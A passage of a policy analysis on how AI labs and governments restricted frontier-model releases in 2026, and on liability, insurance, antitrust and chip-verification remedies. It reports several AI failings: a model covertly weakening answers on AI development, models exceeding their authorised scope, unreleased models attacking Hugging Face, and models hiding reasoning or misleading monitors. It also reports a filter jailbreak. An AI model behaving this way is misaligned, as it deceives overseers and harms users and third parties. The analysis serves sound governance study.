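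The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Eleven of the organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined a programme called Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free usage. Graham expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in 6 to 18 months, which would end the head start.

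Anthropic ended its restriction on access sooner, replacing it with limits on what most people could use the model for. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, but a filter passes requests about certain high-risk topics in cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic described Fable 5 as similar in capability to the model it had withheld in April. Anthropic kept a version without the strict filters, Mythos 5, for trusted organisations.

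Anthropic was under plenty of commercial pressure to widen access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had extended it to more than 200 companies and governments the week before. OpenAI was finishing a comparable model in April, also for selected customers. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* mentions that the company had been valued at $965 billion.

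Anthropic had also announced in April that it planned to develop safeguards, test them on its less powerful Opus models, and eventually offer models of Mythos's class for general use. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company says that the US government, UK AISI and private organisations helped it attack the new safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempted jailbreaks. It admits that this hurt it somewhat with customers, which suggests that sales were not its only concern.

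The April announcement was less of a sacrifice than it seemed, because Graham said Anthropic had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Selective access can also be good business. Axios says it lets AI companies keep hacking abilities in trusted hands while still making money from them, and decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that Anthropic turned down would have had to compete against firms that had a tool it couldn't buy.

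Users did force one change within about a day. Anthropic had disclosed in Fable 5's system card, the document that describes a model and its tests, that the model would quietly give less effective answers to requests for help with developing frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible but kept them in place. Willison (2026) was glad that the limits were now visible but thought that Anthropic should have dropped them altogether. Anthropic may have found this restriction easier to keep than most, because it mainly inconveniences people who build competing models.

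### The US order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which usually restrict physical goods such as advanced chips. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

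The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filter by prompting the model to look for software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that less capable models, including GPT‑5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

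Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong argument about the flaws Amazon's researchers found, but weaker evidence about what else the same trick could unlock, which is presumably what worried the officials. Anthropic suspects that no provider can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. A government that wants to act before then has to rely on narrow findings, most of which will turn out to be harmless.

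Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statute, through a transparent process and on technical grounds. The letter it received at 5:21 pm gave no details of the security concern.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations. It probably returned before Fable 5, despite having fewer filters, because Anthropic knew who those users were. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports that the return followed two weeks of negotiations in Washington, and that Anthropic had worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common framework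 for jailbreaks.

The restriction ended after Anthropic blocked a known bypass with a new classifier and researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the result. But the negotiations probably mattered at least as much as the engineering. Anthropic says the researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", and if the old ones were already that good, the new classifier can't have reduced the overall danger very much.

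The order shows that a government can withdraw a frontier model worldwide in an evening, provided the model runs on computers that its developer or the developer's partners control. It also shows that such orders are imprecise. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's briefing, warns that such controls could apply to any company whose software automatically sends requests to a restricted model, or whose foreign staff use one. Anthropic's rivals could keep selling their own models during the 19 days.

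### OpenAI's Sol and Astra models

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI gave about 20 customers a preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol. It released the model to the public 13 days later, eight days after Fable 5 returned. OpenAI may have chosen these dates to avoid leaving the market to Anthropic, but they are also consistent with a two-week trial planned all along.

A trial of that size can miss rare faults, just as the battery laboratory's tests of 1,000 cells could. If each of the 20 customers runs 1,000 tasks a day, and the model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks, the trial has about a 23% chance of revealing the fault.

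OpenAI was slower with its next flagship, GPT‑6 Astra. In early August it paused parts of its work on the model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its policy on dangerous abilities. Under that policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this might be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI said at the time that it would still release Astra eventually.

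About four weeks later, OpenAI said Astra had reached the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Only trusted testers would initially get the model's most powerful cyber abilities, while everyone else could soon have its other abilities.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI hadn't yet specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company explained that much of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is reasonable, since it is hard to specify safeguards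 for a model nobody has seen. But a company that writes the standard when it already has a finished product to release has a strong incentive to write one that the product can pass.

GPT‑6.1 Astra is the clearest exception to the pattern of short delays. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Vetting customers does little to address that fault, because even a security researcher with no intention of attacking a hospital can't guarantee that the model won't attack one.

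OpenAI gave up a launch in this case, but it still had new products to sell. It had GPT‑6 Astra, and *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT‑6.1 Sol among that week's releases. Holding back one model costs a company less when its next best model is already earning money.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, offering it first to its own staff and to vetted organisations in its Fairwind programme for cyber defenders. Only approved teams within those organisations could use it, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* notes that they could not resell or share their access. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the product, told CNBC that starting this way gave Google more confidence and got the model to defenders as soon as possible.

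Google also said it was working on resistance to prompt injection, protection against misuse in cyber and biological attacks, and monitoring that could stop the model mid-task, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. On 13 October it opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), but people on the free version of Gemini still couldn't use it, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Charging for access makes users somewhat easier to identify, but its main purpose is to earn Google money.

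Argon had strong competition from its first day. By Google's own figures, it scored 77.9% on a software engineering test, against 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for GPT‑6 Astra. The 13-day restriction therefore withheld few general abilities from anyone willing to pay for a rival model, although it may have mattered for cyber skills, which the rivals also limited. It also gave defenders only a short head start. A security team can find many flaws in 13 days but often needs longer to write fixes, test them and get them to users.

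Google had said in September that paid API customers (developers who build the model into their own software) and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get wider access first. The order of release was therefore planned, not a late concession to customers. The date depended on when Google was satisfied that the model was robust, and outsiders could not check that.

### Did sales or safeguards end the restrictions?

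Safeguards and commercial pressure are hard to separate as explanations for the end of the restriction, because commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to build safeguards quickly. Anthropic would have broken its word by selling a model of Mythos's ability to the public without a filter, so the prospect of sales may well have led it to fund one. If so, both explanations would be true. The safeguards would have ended the restriction, and the company's desire for revenue would explain why they arrived in June.

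The best evidence that safeguards influenced a release date would be a failed test that delayed the release until a later pass. The company would have published the test in advance, with a pass mark and an outside examiner. The actual conditions were looser. Anthropic was waiting for safeguards that controlled Mythos's most dangerous abilities, Google was waiting for a model it considered robust, and each company decided for itself when its condition had been met. Fable 5's return in July comes closer to such a test, with a specified technique and a government laboratory to test the fix, but the government had imposed that restriction.

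Even without a published pass mark, a failed test is informative because it shows whether the company will delay a release over the result. GPT‑6.1 Astra missed its date because of a test result, and GPT‑6 Astra was late because OpenAI couldn't rule out such a result. Both delays count against the view that OpenAI always puts sales first. A release a few days after a rival's launch, with no change in the safeguards, would support that view. The dates for GPT‑5.6 Sol fit this pattern, but they would fit an ordinary trial just as well.

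Fable 5 and GPT‑6 Astra reached the public with their strongest cyber abilities still blocked. Based on the two-firm example, we would expect this even from a purely selfish company, since few customers want to break into computers. These limits are therefore fairly durable, but they are poor evidence that a company will resist commercial pressure. A harder test would be an ability that is both dangerous and very profitable, such as running code for hours with wide access to the customer's systems. Anthropic put Fable 5 straight back into Claude Code, where it works this way, and Google recommends Argon for long coding and financial tasks.

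These releases therefore restricted who could use the models or which topics they could address, and mostly did not limit the actions the models could take. None of them resembles the battery laboratory's 20-action menu. They are evidence that companies will hold something back, as they often did in 2026, usually for weeks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would sell only a confined system.

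### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written their competitors into their safety policies. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's 2025 framework covers the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements for that type of ability, but only if

- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
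- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can use an equally capable model with weaker ones. Suppose that OpenAI's filters stop 99 in 100 harmful requests, while those on a rival's equally capable model stop only 60. The third condition would then let OpenAI loosen its filters until they stop only 61. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries each model once succeeds 41% of the time while OpenAI keeps its strict filters and 63% of the time after it loosens them. The first condition should forbid the change because that increase is meaningful. But an attacker who can try the rival's model ten times succeeds more than 99% of the time whatever OpenAI does. Whether the clause permits looser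 filters therefore depends heavily on how easily attackers can keep trying other models, which OpenAI would have to estimate itself.

The requirement to announce the change is the clause's most useful part, because it prevents a company from lowering its safeguards secretly. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because if every careful company adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, who may have promised nothing.

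Rivals can also matter without anyone invoking section 4.3. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the framework tells it to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. Nothing in that step requires an announcement that a rival's behaviour affected the decision. (The August 2026 rewrite may change either provision.)

Anthropic used the same type of argument against the government in June, when it said that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report and that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on sale. The argument is often correct for a single release, but each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no company had to justify.

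Anthropic changed its policy on pausing development in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. In August, while OpenAI was slowing Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its risks and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios called this a bit of a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI.

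The case for the new policy is that if one company stopped alone, less careful rivals would take its place, and the company that stopped, probably the most worried of them, would lose its influence over how the technology develops. The case against it is that companies with similar models rarely have a significant lead, so they would seldom meet the condition for a pause. They are least likely to meet it in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A company also can't measure its lead very well, because its competitors may not have released their strongest models.

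Anthropic has continued to restrict releases under the new policy, withholding Mythos Preview less than two months after adopting it. But it kept developing and using models of that class itself, which a pause in development would have prevented.

### Models that never leave the company

Restricting a model's release limits outsiders' access, but the developer's own staff may keep using the model even if it is never released. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Understanding AI suggested that companies might start routinely keeping their best models for internal use.

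By August, Anthropic had a model that did noticeably better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks but had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was using both models heavily for coding, for work by agents and for generating data. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell.

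Using a model internally can be worth a lot of money to its developer. When Google announced Argon, thousands of its employees were already using it, and a team of Argon agents had found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. Rules that apply only when a company sells a model would not cover such use. They might even encourage a company to keep a dangerous model for internal use only, where it can still speed up research, write software and help train its successors.

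On 24 November Axios published a report citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Its sources said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale and had not found reliable ways to control them. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, some models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

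*Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) reports that employees also feared their leaders would put growth before safety, and that some described executives as "out of touch". The sources are anonymous and, since they took their worries to a journalist, unlikely to be typical of the staff. But two dozen sources is a large number for a leak of this sort, and the companies' replies did not contradict the main claims. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen security.

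People at the companies were debating whether to keep such models internal or offer them to a limited group. One option was to provide them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, without releasing their full capabilities to the public. The battery laboratory has a similar arrangement. This arrangement would bring in less money than a general assistant but more than a model kept internal, so it might appeal to a company that has already decided against a public release.

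IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Anthropic's spokesperson also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The claim is right about two of the three dangers that constrained deployment addresses, though it is also convenient for a company that sells models. Keeping a model internal greatly reduces misuse, because far fewer people can use it. It does little against theft, since the weights still exist and a secret model may be an especially attractive target. It does nothing about a model that exceeds its authority, as OpenAI's unreleased research models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Employees also give internal models wider access, which makes that danger worse.

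An advantage of releasing a model is that thousands of outsiders can test it and complain, as they did within a day about Fable 5's hidden limits. If a model stays internal, the public has to rely on the company's own reports or on employees who talk to journalists.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents deployed only within the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. A model with High cyber abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, and one rated Critical needs them during development. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI decides when they apply and whether it has met them.

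Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view, and not only their sale. Rules would then apply to a developer's decision to let a new model work on the company's own code and servers, as well as its decision to sell the model. The staff who now decide whether to allow this internal use are often the people who most want to use the model.

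## What could keep constraints in place under competition?

A firm in the two-firm example will withhold a few dangerous abilities without outside pressure, but it won't confine its whole product. Making the product general earns the firm an extra 3 a year but adds 1.5 percentage points of risk, so its own loss in a catastrophe, L, would have to exceed 200, rather than the example's 50, to deter it. Courts and insurers can raise L, and customers can reduce the extra earnings. A legislature can also forbid the riskier choice, however the gain compares with the risk.

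### Making firms pay for more of the harm

Liability raises L by making a firm compensate the people it injures. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal for a US federal law, argues that much of this liability already exists. Judge-made law applies to AI systems as it does to other products, and AI companies have traditionally lacked the shield that protects US internet services from many lawsuits. It concludes that Congress needn't write new liability rules for at least the next few years.

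Liability seems reasonable for a deleted inbox or a battery fire. A catastrophe is harder, because a firm worth 150 can't pay more than 150 however much harm it does. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes that when an AI causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court should add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. If a court decides that an incident had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe costing 10,000, it could add 100 to the damages, which the firm can still pay. But the court would largely be guessing at the probability, and a catastrophe might come without a small accident first.

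Compulsory insurance would charge the firm in advance, even if it has persuaded itself that a catastrophe will never happen. If the insurer charges the expected cost of harm to other people, cover of 200 makes a general assistant 3 a year more expensive to insure than a confined system. Switching to the general assistant also raises the firm's own expected loss by 0.75, so the firm would no longer profit from it. Any cover above 150 would be enough. An insurer could also inspect the sandbox and offer a discount for an air gap.

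The premium is hard to set because there are no records of AI catastrophes, whereas fire insurers have records of millions of houses. If the insurer thinks a general assistant adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk, the cover has to exceed 2,250 to change the firm's decision. Insurers can also go bankrupt. US law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but it caps their total liability, which leaves the public exposed to the worst accidents. An AI law would probably need a similar cap to attract insurers, and the cap would weaken the incentive.

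### Making a general assistant less profitable

A government could refuse to buy AI that doesn't run on secured hardware with a limited set of actions. US federal agencies already have a similar rule for cloud services, which usually need security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme. But a requirement that covers only the product the government buys leaves the seller free to offer everyone else a general assistant, as Microsoft did while selling an isolated version of GPT-4 to intelligence agencies.

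The buyer could instead refuse to deal with any company that sells unconfined systems to anyone. In the example, such contracts would have to bring in more than 2.25 a year in profit, or 45% of what each firm earns when both confine their systems. No single agency buys that much. Banks, hospitals and governments together might, but they would have to agree on a standard, and many of them want general assistants for their own staff.

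Certification would make it easier to agree on constraints. An outside body could inspect a system's hardware and try to get past its menu of permitted actions, so that a hospital wouldn't have to rely on the seller's description. RAND's security levels would be a natural scale for rating the hardware, and attack benchmarks could help test the limits on actions. The system would need a new inspection when it changed, for example if a laboratory added a Python tool to its 20-action menu.

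Competition for employees can also push AI companies to adopt safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when someone joins Anthropic, which he leads, because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible for practices that cost little. Losing a few recruits is unlikely to persuade a company to give up general assistants, because doing so would cost it a large part of its income.

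### What the accord and existing laws require

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

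One of the promised controls comes close to confinement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the promise that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies may choose how to keep this promise, so they could rely on training and monitoring without using an air gap or limiting models to a short list of permitted actions.

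The accord is voluntary and, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds no regulatory requirements. It also names no common auditor or testing method, so a good report on one company might mean less than a mediocre report on another. Its most useful provisions may be the agreement to meet and set shared standards, and the acknowledgement that lawmakers might later make its steps law.

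Some laws already bind companies competing to build advanced AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep both the model and its physical infrastructure secure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and how they protect unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from January 2027.

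None of these three laws makes a developer run its models on isolated computers or limit them to a list of actions. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act, comes closest. Its measures against models that try to copy themselves elsewhere include sandboxes. A company can therefore sell a general assistant to 100 million people under all three laws if it handles the risks as they require.

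SB 53 gives voluntary constraints some legal force. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but OpenAI earned that much every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, so the law makes it harder to drop a constraint secretly than openly.

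### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the industry in September to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
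3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They matter for confinement because, working inside a company, they might notice when it loosens its limits, a change its rivals can't easily see.

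In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the proposal most like constrained deployment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

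This temporarily restricts what the model may do during internal deployment, a stage that release rules don't cover. The company loses fairly little, because it can sell the new model while it waits and its researchers can keep using the old one. It gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one in research. Enforcement would be harder, because the same model can write code for a customer's website and for its own successor, so someone has to know what the code is for.

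Anthropic has already delayed some training and internal use of its models, but not its products. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that it delayed the internal deployment of an advanced model and plans to move another 100 employees to safety and security work. Earlier the same month, it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

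Amodei's principles have little legal force until Congress acts. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that US legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will control both chambers from January and their leaders have called for an AI safety bill. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

### Limits based on perplexity

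A common limit needs a common way to measure progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure tests how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that really came next, then

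log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better prediction gives a lower figure.

Pachocki puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. If he uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki expects entirely new abilities to emerge as prediction improves, even though these gains look small.

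Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki set neither the first limit nor a date for it. Developers have little to agree to without a figure and a milestone.

The measure has gaps, several of which Pachocki concedes. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists them:

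- Developers test on different text, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular useful or dangerous task.
- It ignores later training, including the methods that teach a model to reason step by step.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible figure, and small gains near it may bring large leaps in ability.

The third gap is serious. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's figure could have permitted nearly all the progress between the two models, including agents that can run code for hours. Pachocki's proposal would therefore need the other measurements it allows alongside perplexity.

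Publishing the figures still helps, because it gives rivals information that a company would normally keep to itself. draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Anthropic has also published its models' perplexity. Developers could also use such a threshold to trigger confinement instead of a halt. A model that crossed it would run only on isolated servers, with a short list of permitted actions, until its developer could monitor it adequately. The developer would lose less this way than by not training the model.

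### Would an agreement between companies be legal?

Competition law may forbid rivals to agree on restraint. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they treat a few types, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause, in which companies agree when they won't develop or release products, looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

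Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but little stops a rival from carrying on. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. But the notifications, checks and penalties that would make the scheme work are also evidence that the companies have an agreement.

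Companies that agree with each other to keep constraints in place might violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple damages.

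An agreement between rivals to confine their models should carry less antitrust risk if it covers only security during training, since customers lose no product. If the rivals agree not to sell a general assistant to anyone, they could face the same antitrust charge as companies that agree to pause, because they are withholding a product that people want to buy.

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposed legal safe harbours for safety cooperation, or official guidance that courts should weigh the benefits of such cooperation. A statute would work better, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use one to hide ordinary collusion.

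### Who decides who gets access?

Several critics accept that AI companies need limits but object to who would set them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when it proposed slowing the race. He argues against trusting the industry to police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in a statement quoted by Freedom Bunker that regulating the largest developers would let established firms write the rules and shut others out. He also asks who would oversee the officials who could switch a model off.

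The events of June gave this objection some force. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) appeared two days before the US government withdrew Anthropic's models. Security researchers said the limits lacked a factual basis. Officials may have had evidence they didn't share, but if so, nobody outside the government could check whether the danger was real or whether officials were treating one company unfairly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration was restricting and selectively releasing models with few rules and little transparency. It also reported that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT‑5.6, so the short preview of Sol may not have been OpenAI's choice.

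Restricting who may use a model concentrates power more than restricting what it can do. Selective access, as with Mythos Preview, favours the organisations that a developer picks. If the law instead limited models to a short list of actions for a certain kind of work, anyone could buy the same product. But the developer's own staff, or a government with a special exemption, could still use the unrestricted weights to do things that nobody else could.

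A fair system would need published criteria, a right of appeal and evaluators whom the developer can't dismiss. These safeguards take time, so the law could allow emergency orders that last a few days and require the government to justify them afterwards. Anthropic asked for a similar arrangement in June.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's September essay. According to Outlook India, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. If they did only that, the strongest models would stay with a few developers, so rules against concentration have to cover internal deployment too.

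### Checking an international agreement through chips

A law that binds only American companies does little to constrain foreign developers or people who run open-weight models. An international agreement could cover the foreign developers, but only if each government could check what the others were doing.

Tamper-resistant chips, such as the flexHEGs proposed by Petrie and colleagues, might help keep constraints in place. Suppose two governments agree that models above a certain size will run only with approved monitoring software. The guarantee processor beside each AI chip could block such a model from running without that software, and inspectors could check the processor's signed records without seeing either side's weights.

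Each government would need to trust that the other hadn't built a back door into the chips or a secret data centre that used different ones. Each would also own the machines it had promised not to tamper with, and could spend years attacking them in private. Chips already in use lack a guarantee processor, so inspectors would have to count them or wait until they became obsolete. No flexHEG that can withstand attack by a state exists yet, so this remedy is more suited to the 2030s than to 2027.

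The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports tighter restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These should lengthen the American lead and so allow more time for American rules. But if China has to build its own chips, the United States can't require a guarantee processor in them, which makes a verified agreement harder to reach.

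Political support is also thin. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's monopoly. The US and Chinese governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't verify that either country was complying with limits on AI. In July, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support work on these tools.

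### How long could one country hold out?

If Congress passed a law in 2027 and no other country joined, American companies would no longer have to fear losing customers to one another, because they would all face the same rule. Amodei says their models are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models trailed by about four months in general ability and up to seven in cyberattack skills.

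A limit on a given ability delays misuse by between four months and a year. After that, someone who wants a working exploit can get it from another model, and the American limit protects few people. Defenders can use the delay to repair their systems, but lawmakers would have to identify the dangerous ability as soon as it appeared, because if a rule took eight months to write, a free model might already have the same ability.

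Limits that protect people from a developer's own systems can last longer. A Chinese model on the market doesn't make an American model less likely to escape during training, so sealed training environments and embedded evaluators remain useful after foreign developers catch up. But these measures slow the developer down, which can help its rivals. Suppose each new generation of American models loses a full 60 to 90 days to Amodei's waiting period, while Chinese developers lose none. A six-month lead would last two generations with a 90-day wait, and a twelve-month lead would last six with a 60-day wait. At two generations a year, that is one to three years. The real loss should be smaller, because people and older models continue the research during the wait.

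Insurance and liability rules can reach a foreign company that has customers or property in the United States, because it cannot easily escape a rule that applies to every seller. They can do little about model weights posted anonymously on a foreign server. Procurement rules can last as long as buyers want them, since a hospital that needs a confined system still needs one when a cheaper general assistant appears. Neither approach would be enough to confine the whole market.

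A national ban on selling general assistants would probably be the first constraint to fail. In 2026, customers kept paying for the best closed models even though open ones were cheaper and only months behind, but those closed models could also read their email and run their code. If domestic companies could sell only products limited to a short menu of actions, many customers would switch to a foreign or open model as soon as one was good enough, and the companies that lost them would complain to Congress.

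Any national law should therefore make securing the model weights an early requirement. This takes nothing away from customers, and all these estimates assume that rivals have to build their own models, whereas a rival that steals the weights catches up immediately.
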